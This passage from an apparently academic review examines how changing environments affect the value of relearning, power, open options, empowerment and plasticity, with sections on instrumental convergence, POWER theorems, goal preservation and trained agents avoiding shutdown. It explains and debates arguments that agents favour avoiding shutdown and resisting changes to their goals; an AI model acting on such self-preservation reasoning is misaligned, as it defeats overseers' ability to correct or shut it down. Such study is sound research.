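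The data are consistent with more educated farmers learning faster. When nobody had experience with the new seeds, these farmers made no more profit from them than others did. Rosenzweig reports that their advantage appeared after some use and later shrank. We would also expect it to shrink if the ability to learn raises profits only because things change. Once everyone knows how to grow a seed, learning quickly is no longer an advantage, but it becomes one again when a new variety arrives.

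In an experiment in Kenya, Duflo and colleagues gave randomly chosen farmers a subsidy for a fixed dose of fertiliser, and the more educated farmers profited no more from it than the others. Rosenzweig explains that the seeds were not new and the experimenters had already chosen the dose, so the farmers had little to learn or decide. This explanation fits the Indian results, but it was made after the fact. A proper test would give some farmers a familiar seed and others an unfamiliar one, and let both groups choose how much fertiliser to use.

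Indian families also responded to the higher return. Between 1971 and 1982, school enrolment among households that farmed their own land rose more in areas of rapid technical change, even after allowing for wealth and the presence of a school. Enrolment among landless households did not rise more in those areas. The children of landless labourers were unlikely to choose seeds or fertiliser, so they had less use for the ability to learn about them. But these households were also poorer, and Rosenzweig acknowledges that they may have been unable to afford more schooling.

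### When change rewards a particular skill

Change can raise the return to a specific skill without raising the return to general education. After India opened its economy to trade and foreign finance, employers in Mumbai had more use for English. Munshi and Rosenzweig surveyed the families of about 4,700 students in the city and compared parents who had attended English-language schools with those who had attended local-language schools. Among parents with the same number of years of schooling, the earnings advantage of the English-language schools rose from 17 to 27 per cent for men and from 3 to 27 per cent for women. According to Rosenzweig, the return to an extra year of schooling stayed at about 10 per cent throughout.

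This was a single lasting shift, and parents could see which skill it favoured. An agent in that situation gains more from learning the favoured skill than from preparing for change in general. The ability to relearn is most useful when further changes are likely and the agent cannot tell what they will require. Indian farmers were closer to this second situation because new seeds kept arriving.

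Neither Indian study shows whether the return to general ability falls when change becomes very fast. New seeds arrived slowly enough for farmers to learn to grow them and profit from the knowledge, so the Green Revolution covers only the range in which faster change raises the return. The new seeds made old knowledge less useful, as in the relearning example, but they also raised the profits available, so some of the higher return to schooling may have come from the larger rewards for good farming.

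### Firms in stable, moderate and turbulent markets

Research on firms provides some evidence that the payoff from general skills can fall when change is fast. The dynamic-capabilities school emphasises a firm's ability to renew its resources, which is a general skill in the sense used here. Its members disagree about whether this ability gives a larger advantage in fast-changing markets or becomes less effective there. Schilke (2014), in *On the contingent value of dynamic capabilities for competitive advantage*, proposed that each side is right at some rates of change.

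Schilke surveyed informants in 279 firms at more than one point in time. The study measured two dynamic capabilities, managing alliances with other companies and developing new products, and separately measured how dynamic each firm's market was. Separate measures matter because earlier researchers had often identified dynamic capabilities by looking for successful firms, which makes it impossible to test whether the capabilities cause success. Both capabilities were more strongly associated with competitive advantage in moderately dynamic markets than in stable or highly dynamic ones.

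This is the same inverted U as in the relearning example, but the cause may be different. Schilke defines dynamic capabilities as routines, learned patterns of behaviour that a firm repeats, and excludes improvisation. A routine for developing products depends on some things staying the same, such as how long customers take to accept a new product. Very rapid change could therefore make the routine itself outdated, and a capability that looks general would then be partly specific.

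The result is an association in survey data, so it can't establish that building these capabilities would help a given firm. Pooled results from many studies of firms also show larger benefits from dynamic capabilities in changing environments than in stable ones. They show no fall in benefits, but this need not contradict Schilke, because a comparison of only two groups can't detect a peak between them. The pooled benefits of ordinary capabilities, which help a firm do its present work well, are also larger in changing environments, which is harder to square with the distinction between specific and general skills. One possible reason is that ordinary capabilities such as good marketing or efficient production remain useful through many of the changes that firms face, as a machinist's skill remains useful after a change of employer.

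### Self-improving AI agents on changing tasks

An AI agent can make similar investments by revising its own instructions, writing tools for itself or recording methods that worked. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate how the rate of environmental change affects the payoff of these investments. The closest evidence is from Kozielska and Weissing's simulations of evolution, in which learning was more likely to evolve when the environment changed more often. But their environments changed only between lifetimes, and the simulated animals did not improve their own ability to learn.

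An agent's improvement over a long series of tasks is not enough to show that change makes self-improvement more useful. If the tasks are similar, the agent may be picking up specific skills, such as how to handle the quirks of one website, and its scores will rise even if it is no better at learning. If the tasks vary, its scores may rise because it has stored methods that work on all of them, which would be just as useful if the tasks never changed.

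A suitable experiment would use the same pool of tasks throughout and vary only how often the agent has to switch between kinds of task. At each switching rate, an agent that can improve itself would compete with an otherwise identical agent that cannot. Both would have the same total budget of time and computing, so time spent on improvement would leave less for tasks. At the end, the experimenters would remove any stored answers, give both agents new kinds of task, and count how many attempts each takes to become competent. This final test is needed to tell whether the self-improving agent had learned to learn faster or had only acquired more specific skills.

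## Do changing goals make power and open options worth more?

An agent whose tasks keep changing seems to have more reason to build up resources and keep its options open. For example, a charged battery and a place near the lifts stay useful when the delivery robot's orders change. But most of the theory of power is about what agents with many different but fixed goals would have in common, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to an agent with changing tasks.

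### The instrumental convergence thesis

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. This is the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. One such aim is self-preservation, since an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it survives, even if it places no value on survival itself.

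Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates two claims, that power would help with many goals and that agents will pursue it. The first does not establish the second. Money would help most people with many of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Arguments that AI systems will disempower humanity need an even stronger claim, about how far agents would go to get power.

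In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the instrumental convergence thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are random and working out which choices they would favour. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Over a series of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and keeping one's present desires, but none towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

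Counting outcomes explains the bias towards later choices. Suppose one path leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of two. If the agent's values for the three outcomes are random and independent, the second path offers the best outcome two times out of three.

### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed this kind of counting into theorems about Markov decision processes. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and define the POWER of a state s as

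POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, R) − R(s)].

R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and E averages over the draws. V*(s, R) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect starting from s if R were its reward function. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

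A small graph from the paper shows how this works. From its starting point, an agent can shut down, go left or go right, and it can never come back. The right side has two places, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The left side also has two, but the agent can stay only in the first and must return there immediately after visiting the second. Each place gives a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of one draw is 1/2, and the average of the higher of two is 2/3.

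| The agent is | What it can do | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut down | nothing else, ever | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| in the first place on the left | stay, or visit the second place and return | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| in a place on the right | stay, or move to the other place and stay there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The value for the left lies between the other two because the agent can choose the better place only on every second step. On the other steps, it has to take the first place, whether that place is good or bad.

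These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only reward is for being shut down, then shutdown has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, then the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many reassignments as it has less. Going right is also optimal under at least as many reassignments as going left, because whenever a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching places makes right better, but the reverse does not always hold.

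For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most reassignments also favour avoiding any single state with no exit. Designers often model shutdown as such a state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. Even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's usual score, staying alive is usually better than being caught by a ghost, because a living player can reach thousands of situations and stay in them.

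The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. The results matter mainly for moves that are hard to undo. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the two states' POWER differs by at most 0.01.

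Thorstad questions whether options should be measured by counting states. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either of the other directions, so most reassignments of rewards would favour entering it. But any sophisticated agent would see that its states are much alike, and would value the whole network about as much as a single shutdown state. Under the theorem, they count as separate options because any reward can be assigned to any state.

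### When the task can be redrawn

These theorems average over reward functions that different agents might have. Each agent's own reward function never changes, so the agent has no use for options that would serve only other goals. For example, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most reassignments of those values would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad calls the reassignments "motivationally inert" because they have no influence on what the agent does.

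If the agent's task can change, however, the average becomes part of its own calculation. The following derivation is an illustration and goes beyond what Turner and colleagues prove. Suppose that between any two steps there is a probability h that a new reward function, drawn from the same distribution, replaces the present one. To keep things simple, this can happen only once, and the agent sees the new rewards immediately. The value of being in state s with task R is then

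V(s, R) = R(s) + γ · max E[(1 − h) · V(s′, R) + h · W(s′)],

where the maximum is over the agent's actions and E averages over the next state, s′. W(s′) is what s′ is worth to an optimal agent on average over all the tasks it might get. Rearranging the definition of POWER gives

W(s′) = (average reward in s′) + (γ/(1 − γ)) · POWER(s′).

If the average reward across tasks is the same in every state, W ranks states exactly as POWER does. The agent gives this ranking no weight at h = 0 and more weight as h rises.

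An example with invented numbers shows how likely a change must be to alter the agent's choice. The delivery robot must enter one of two wings of the building, and the door locks behind it. Path A leads to one outcome, worth 0.9 under the present task. Path B leads to a choice of three outcomes, the best of which is worth 0.7. With probability q, new values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 replace all the old ones before the robot makes its final choice. The outcome on path A is then worth 0.5 on average. The best of the three on path B is worth 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. Path B is better if

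0.7(1 − q) + 0.75q > 0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q,

which is true when q is above 4/9. At q = 0.2, path A is worth 0.82 and path B 0.71. At q = 0.6, they are worth 0.66 and 0.73.

Each outcome added to path B helps less than the one before. With ten outcomes, q has to be above about 0.33, and even with an unlimited number it has to be above 2/7, or about 0.29. If a change is less likely than that, no number of open options makes up for path B's lower present value.

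The robot also has to be able to use its options. If the new task arrives after its final choice, or if it never learns the new values, path B is worth no more than path A under that task. If it learns them half the time, q has to be above about 0.62 for path B to be better. Open options are therefore worth more to an agent that can get information about its task. The values of the three outcomes must also vary separately. If they are always equal, as in Dreamland, having three outcomes is no better than having one.

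### Options the agent can use in time

Now suppose the task can change repeatedly. At every step, the robot collects the value of its chosen outcome, and there is a probability h that new values replace all the old ones. γ is 0.99. If the robot on path B can switch instantly between its three outcomes, it always has the best of them. Path B is then the better choice whenever h is above about 0.008.

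If switching takes five steps without reward, and the robot cannot change course on the way, path B is better only when h is between about 0.01 and 0.17. When the values change faster than that, they often change again before the robot has gained much from switching. When h is above about 0.25, switching is never worthwhile, so the robot stays where it is and averages 0.5 after the first change on either path. Path A is then better because it gives more reward at the start.

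Open options, like faster relearning, are therefore most useful at moderate rates of change. When tasks change very fast, an option is valuable only if the agent can use it before the next change. A place by the lifts may still be valuable because every floor is close, while access to a second building across town is worth almost nothing.

### Which tasks are likely to come next?

Some positions give an agent more power for one kind of task and less for another. Tarsney, who defends a limited version of the instrumental convergence thesis, uses this to show how little the thesis can predict. An agent's options are a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. If one position offers all the lotteries of another plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, almost any agent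 will choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Real choices rarely meet these conditions, because most open some possibilities and close others.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible would choose the first position, which guarantees a perfect outcome, over the second, which gives about a 92 per cent chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes would choose the second position, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of success instead of 11 per cent.

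This is less of a problem when tasks change, because the agent can learn from experience which tasks tend to come up. Averaging over those tasks gives it a complete ranking of its positions. But the ranking is specific to those tasks, so it favours power in general only if the tasks are very diverse. An office robot whose next order is probably another delivery has good reason to keep its battery charged and stay near the lifts, but not to get control of the company's bank account.

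Tarsney sees an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome they choose. Such power is useful for any goal, and so for any sequence of tasks. If agents live among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power is risky and closes off attractive options such as a quiet private life, so the thesis predicts much less about their behavior.

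### An agent rewarded for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, deliberately added a term of this kind to an agent's reward. They wanted to stop agents from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, without having to list everything an agent should leave alone. They reasoned that damage matters because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Besides its reward for the current task, the agent therefore receives

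r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V*(s, i),

where the sum is over possible future tasks i. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and V*(s, i) is how well an optimal agent could do it starting from s. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. If reaching it takes N steps, V* is γ^N, and if the agent can no longer reach it, V* is 0. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends. Before that it is 1 − γ, the chance that the task ends at any given step, which is in effect the change rate for tasks. The weight β is as high as it can be while the agent still completes its current task.

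Breaking the vase makes every state with an unbroken vase permanently unreachable, so it lowers the sum. The method also works when the current task makes some irreversible change unavoidable. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, which are small grids with simple objects, the agent has to push a box out of its way and cannot restore the starting position afterwards. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start had no incentive to keep the box movable, so it took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck. The agent with the future-task reward took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

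If only the agent can change a room, preserving options mostly means avoiding damage. In a changing environment, other people's actions can also close options, which gives the agent a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They say it exists if an agent with no current task could collect more of the extra reward by departing from a default policy, such as doing nothing.

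In one demonstration, an agent has to reach a goal square in a small restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square further each time the agent acts, and a person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The fastest route to the goal leaves the sushi alone, and the agent took that route when it had no extra reward. When it was also rewarded for keeping future tasks possible, it took a longer route and pushed the sushi off the belt in every episode, because no future task can involve the sushi once someone has eaten it.

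A simplified version with two states gives the exact condition for interference. In the first state the sushi is on the belt, and in the second, which is permanent, someone has eaten it. Doing nothing leads to the second state, but the agent can act to stay in the first. From the first state it can still reach both targets, and from the second only one. Interference pays if

F(sushi uneaten) > (1 − γ) · F(sushi eaten).

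At γ = 0.99, this is true unless the agent is at least a hundred times more likely to get a task that requires the sushi to be gone. The incentive is therefore hard to avoid by adjusting the list of future tasks.

Krakovna and colleagues remove it by changing what the agent gets credit for. They imagine a second agent that has followed the default policy since the start and has now reached a state s′. Both agents then try the same future task, and the real one receives its reward only when both have finished. If nothing in the environment is random, the value of the task becomes

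min(V*(s, i), V*(s′, i)).

The agent gets no extra reward for saving sushi that would have been gone under the default policy, but it still loses reward for breaking a vase that would have survived. Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy can then collect more of the extra reward than the default policy. In the restaurant, interference fell from one act per episode to none, and from 0.64 to 0.05 when a neural network only estimated the values.

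Because of the minimum, the agent also gets no extra reward for becoming able to do more than it could by default. The method therefore prevents the agent from losing power but doesn't encourage it to gain more.

The proof covers only environments without chance events, which excludes most of the changing environments described so far because they change at random. Krakovna and colleagues leave that case for later work. They also assume a specified default policy, although "doing nothing" can be hard to define for a real system. The robot's incentives also depend on when the default policy starts. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. If the default policy restarts from the latest state, the vase will break by default once the door is open, so the robot has no incentive to close it. If the default policy starts from the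 beginning of the episode, the door was never opened, so the robot is rewarded for closing it.

### When the agent's own goal may change

So far, the agent has valued reward from a new task as much as reward from the old one. This is reasonable for a robot meant to carry out whatever orders it has. But if an agent cares about one particular result and expects to stop caring about it, open options can be worth less to it.

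An agent is more likely to work for its present final goal in the future if it still has that goal then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to that goal. Bostrom calls this aim goal-content integrity.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the one outcome on path A is worth 0.6 by the agent's present goal, and the three on path B are worth 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. If the agent is certain to keep its goal, it takes path B and gets 0.7. But suppose that, with probability q, it will have a new and unrelated goal before it makes its final choice. Judged by its present goal, its choice among the three outcomes would then be random, with an average value of 0.4. This makes path B worth 0.7 − 0.3q, so path A is better when q is above 1/3. The agent then gives up options so that its later self cannot misuse them. If it does take path B, it would give up as much as 0.3q in value to prevent the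 change. If q were instead the probability of a new assigned task, with values redrawn as before, path B would be better for any q.

Training can favour preparing for the next task only if the agent's credit horizon during training extends past a switch of tasks. Which case applies to a trained agent therefore depends partly on that horizon.

Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent might change its own goals on purpose. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, in a way that others can check, so that they will make deals with it. Gallow's result supports a general tendency towards goal preservation, since agents with random desires are biased towards preserving them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges the idea that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It argues that once an agent has given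 up a goal, it cannot be irrational for failing to serve it, so there is no moment at which giving it up is a mistake. Because this argument is only about what rationality requires, preserving goals could still be useful in most cases, and agents might therefore resist changes to them. Tarsney's results don't settle the matter, because they assume agents are certain their goals will stay the same.

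### Which goals does training leave open?

Turner and colleagues consider all possible reassignments of rewards, but training limits which goals an agent can end up with. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a goal of getting the coin and a goal of reaching the end were both compatible with the agent's behaviour. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

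Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent faces a situation unlike any in training, in which it can shut down or carry on. The agent can collect the reward for the shutdown state only once. So if a goal in the set makes shutting down the best choice, it must give the shutdown state a higher reward than any state that the agent could visit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those states gives a goal under which the agent carries on. The new goal fits the training experience equally well, because neither state appeared in training.

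With n states available for such swaps, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent if n is 9. A state qualifies for a swap if its discounted number of visits is above 1. A state where the agent can remain once it arrives qualifies if it is up to 22 steps away with γ = 0.9, or up to 459 steps away with γ = 0.99. An agent that learns to value the distant future therefore has more reason to stay switched on.

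Krakovna and Kramar turn this count into a prediction by assuming that training picks a goal at random from the set. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible. A person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Three of these four options are bad, but the person is not 75 per cent likely to choose a bad one, because experience with other animals and other people's property still applies. AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is. If an agent has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar settings, it may do the same in a new one.

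This is a strong objection to the figure of n/(n + 1), which rests on the assumption that a reward function that makes sense of many situations is no more likely than one whose rewards are scrambled in situations that did not occur in training. The objection does not show that trained agents will generalise as their designers intended. The CoinRun agent also generalised from its experience to a new level, but it relied on the wrong feature of that experience.

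More varied training might help correct such mistakes. If the coin had been in a different place on each level, an agent that ran to the end would often have missed it, so the goal of reaching the end would no longer have fitted its training. Each additional situation in which the agent behaves well can only narrow the set of goals that fit its training. Thorstad argues that mistaken generalisation becomes less likely as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of environments.

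Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, however, at least n/(n + 1) of the remaining goals still favour avoiding shutdown in a situation that is cut off from everything in training, because the agent's experience places no limits on the rewards there. In their model, more varied training helps only by making such situations rarer. In Thorstad's view, it should also improve the agent's behaviour in the new situations that remain, because the agent learns which features matter. Researchers could test the two positions against each other by training agents on progressively more varied tasks and giving them all the same unfamiliar choice about shutdown.

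Varying the tasks may also teach an agent to value a means for its own sake if that means is useful in all of them. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, in settings with plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. Moving the chests or changing their contents would not rule out a goal of collecting keys, because keys would help every time. To rule it out, training would have to include tasks in which keys are useless and collecting them lowers reward.

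## Does change reward influence over the world or responsiveness to it?

An agent can deal with change by controlling its environment or by adapting to it. When workmen keep moving a wall, the delivery robot can stop them, for instance by parking in front of it, or it can learn the new route each time. Information theory has measures of both control and adaptation, so we can ask whether more of one means less of the other.

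### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a channel capacity, which is the most information a channel can reliably carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions A to its later observation O:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O).

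The mutual information I(A; O) is the average number of bits the observation reveals about the action. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all ways of choosing actions, p(a), so it depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. Like POWER, empowerment is higher where the agent has more options, but its definition doesn't use rewards.

If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is. In open space, its next action can put it in any of five squares, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits. In a dead end with walls on three sides, it can only stay or back out, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues describe a ten-by-ten maze in which empowerment over five moves ranged from 3.46 bits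 (11 reachable squares) in the worst position to 5.52 bits (46 squares) in the best.

Unnoticed change can lower empowerment. Suppose that at each step, with probability h, a fair coin decides whether a robot's left and right controls are normal or swapped. If the robot knows their current setting, it has 1 bit of empowerment over its next move. If it knows only the setting one step ago, it goes the wrong way with probability h/2, and its empowerment falls to 0.53 bits at h = 0.2, 0.19 bits at h = 0.5 and zero at h = 1.

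Responding to the world is often part of controlling it. Salge and colleagues state as a general rule that knowing more about the state of the world can raise an agent's average empowerment and never lowers it. Being able to adjust its actions along the way can also help, so *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures a person's empowerment on the assumption that they watch the results as they act.

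Seeking empowerment differs from seeking information. According to Salge and colleagues, an agent that has high empowerment but knows little else about its surroundings has no incentive to explore them. It may instead alter its surroundings to gain more influence, the subject of *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). When several agents share an environment, one can sometimes gain empowerment only by reducing another's.

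### Plasticity and its relation to empowerment

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define a matching measure of responsiveness. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations influence its actions. For one agent in one environment, where each action comes before the observation with the same number, it is

plasticity = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁),

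where the sum is over steps i. Each term measures how much better someone could predict the agent's next action if they knew its observations so far as well as its past actions. Information theorists call this sum directed information. Abel and colleagues extend it to any two stretches of time, and for a set of environments they take the highest value in the set. An agent that follows a fixed script whatever it sees has zero plasticity.

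In this framework, an agent is a rule that turns the history so far into the next action, and an environment is a rule that turns the history into the next observation. Swapping the names of actions and observations turns an agent into an environment and vice versa, so the influence of observations on actions is both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment. In an example from Abel and colleagues, two poker players, Alice and Bob, observe each other's actions, and Alice's influence on Bob is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

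A conservation law connects the two directions of influence:

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A).

The left side is the total information shared between the sequence of actions and the sequence of observations. The right side splits it into the influence of actions on observations, which is the agent's empowerment, and the influence of observations on later actions, which is its plasticity. The shared information can't exceed what either sequence could contain. With two possible actions and two possible observations, that is at most one bit per step, so over 100 steps empowerment and plasticity add up to at most 100 bits.

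The table applies these definitions to a lever and a light over 100 steps.

| What the agent does | What the light does | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| sets the lever at random | matches the lever | 100 bits | 0 |
| copies the light's last state | goes on or off at random | 0 | 99 bits |
| always sets the lever to "on" | matches the lever | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the last row has complete control of the light and uses it, but has zero empowerment because its actions and observations never vary. The conservation law is about the influence an agent's actions actually have. If empowerment is instead defined as the most influence the agent's actions could have on all 100 observations, this agent has 100 bits.

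### Does the trade-off favour control or adaptation?

Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and a hidden coin flip determines whether the light changes. In each room further right, the lever has more effect and the coin has less, until at the far right the mouse controls the light completely. If the coin's bias drifts over time, a mouse that stays at the far right never finds out. Control can therefore prevent an agent from learning about change.

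The theorem doesn't establish that a changing environment favours either control or responsiveness, because it includes neither a reward nor a rate of change. Its upper limit also constrains only agents that are close to that limit. For example, a robot with eight possible moves and a good camera has a limit of 300 bits over 100 steps. If its empowerment is 20 bits and its plasticity is 30 bits, it has room to increase both.

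The limit applies to both quantities over the same stretches of time, so an agent can spend the morning watching the workmen and the afternoon moving their barriers. The limit also doesn't cover control that the agent could have but isn't using. For example, a mouse in the far-left room is learning about the coin, but it can still walk to the far right and control a light whenever it wants.

Plasticity requires some unpredictability. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, even one that changes often. If a wall moves on a fixed timetable and nothing is random, the robot's past actions determine everything it has seen, so its observations don't help predict its next action. But unpredictability doesn't make plasticity useful. An agent that copies a random light has almost the highest plasticity possible, but gains nothing unless copying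 earns a reward.

An agent can also have high plasticity without learning, as a thermostat does when it responds to the temperature. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore proposes reporting plasticity together with a measure of how much the agent updates itself, such as the change in its parameters.

Whether control or adaptation earns more reward depends on how much reward the agent loses by doing each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot loses 10 units of reward relearning its route each time the wall moves, and that moves are rare enough for it to finish relearning. If h is the chance that the wall moves on a given step, the robot loses an average of 10h units per step by adapting. If guarding the wall prevents every move but loses the robot 0.5 units per step in missed deliveries, guarding is better when h is above 0.05.

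The robot could instead wait until the workmen arrive and give up 8 units each time to turn them away. This loses 8h per step, which at every change rate is less than the 10h lost by adapting. If turning them away loses 12 units, adapting is better at every rate. So faster change favours control if the agent can prevent any number of changes for the same total loss, but not if it has to prevent them one by one. The example also treats every change as a loss, although moving a wall might open a shorter route.

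### The big world hypothesis

An agent may need to keep adapting even if its world never changes. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". In a notice of an earlier talk by Javed, the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023) wrote that such an agent can't represent the best policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that any agent that is part of its world must be smaller than that world, so it can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a small agent has to take in, keep and discard the right information.

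Sutton, Koop and Silver, in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, show that an agent can do better in a fixed world if it never settles on a final answer. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, describes the experiments in detail. In one, an agent wanders at random among twenty places, a stretch of ten black ones and a stretch of ten white ones. On some steps it looks at the colour of its current place, which it must first predict. It can't tell where it is, and its only memory is a single number that sets its predicted probability of black.

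The best fixed prediction, 50 per cent, gives an average loss of 0.69 on a standard measure of prediction error. An agent that adjusted its prediction after every look did much better, because a place near a black one is usually black too. Its loss was 0.10 when it looked on 80 per cent of steps, 0.24 when it looked on half of them and 0.45 when it looked on 20 per cent. These losses are equivalent to giving the right colour a probability of about 90, 79 and 64 per cent.

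When the agent adjusted its prediction by very large amounts, it became so confident after a run of black places that it was slow to correct itself among the white ones, and it did worse than the fixed prediction. When it looked rarely, it did better if its prediction drifted back towards 50 per cent between looks, since an old observation is a poor guide to the present colour.

The same approach worked in the board game Go, whose rules never change. On a five-by-five board, one program learned afresh during each game by simulating play from the current position. It won most of its games against a program that had learned a single general solution, even though it had less total time to learn. There are far too many possible positions for either program to learn each one separately, so it helped to concentrate on those that might come up next.

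Continual learning helps in these cases because the agents have limited capacity. In the colour task, a fixed rule that used the last colour seen and the time since then could also make good predictions. The agent lacks that memory, and its adjustable number partly makes up for it. Similarly, an RL² agent adapts through its memory while its weights stay fixed, so whether it has "stopped learning" depends partly on whether changes in memory count as learning.

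Giving an agent more memory won't necessarily improve its performance if its problems also become more complex. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models decision-makers with limited memory in this situation. If memory grows faster than complexity, their performance approaches that of an ideal Bayesian learner. Otherwise, performance can eventually get worse, even as memory grows.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, an agent with suitable training might work in the real world without further learning. But even with a good general model of buildings, the delivery robot would need at least some memory of what it had recently seen to know where the workmen have put the wall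 today.

### Interactivity

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define an agent so that it is always smaller than its world. Their example of a suitable world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can simulate any computer, so a finite pattern of cells could in principle be an agent that is always smaller than the grid.

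Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

K(future) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the agent's future behaviour, meaning its next T observations and actions. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so given the agent's past behaviour as input. Interactivity is high if the future is complex but the past makes it much easier to describe.

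An agent that repeats one action has almost no interactivity, because a short program can describe its future with or without its past. An agent that acts on coin flips also has little, because knowing its past doesn't shorten the description of its future. But an agent that endlessly repeats an irregular pattern of 1,000 bits has about 1,000 bits of interactivity, because a program for its next 1,000 bits must contain the whole pattern unless it can copy the pattern from the past. This agent keeps track of its place in the pattern but learns nothing new, so high interactivity doesn't prove that an agent is learning in the ordinary sense.

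There is no general method for computing the length of the shortest program. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore also define a practical version that uses the errors of the agent's own predictions about its future behaviour:

Σ [(error of a frozen predictor)² − (error of a predictor that keeps learning)²].

The sum covers the next several steps, and both predictors start out identical. The agent scores well by behaving in ways it can't yet predict but can quickly learn to predict.

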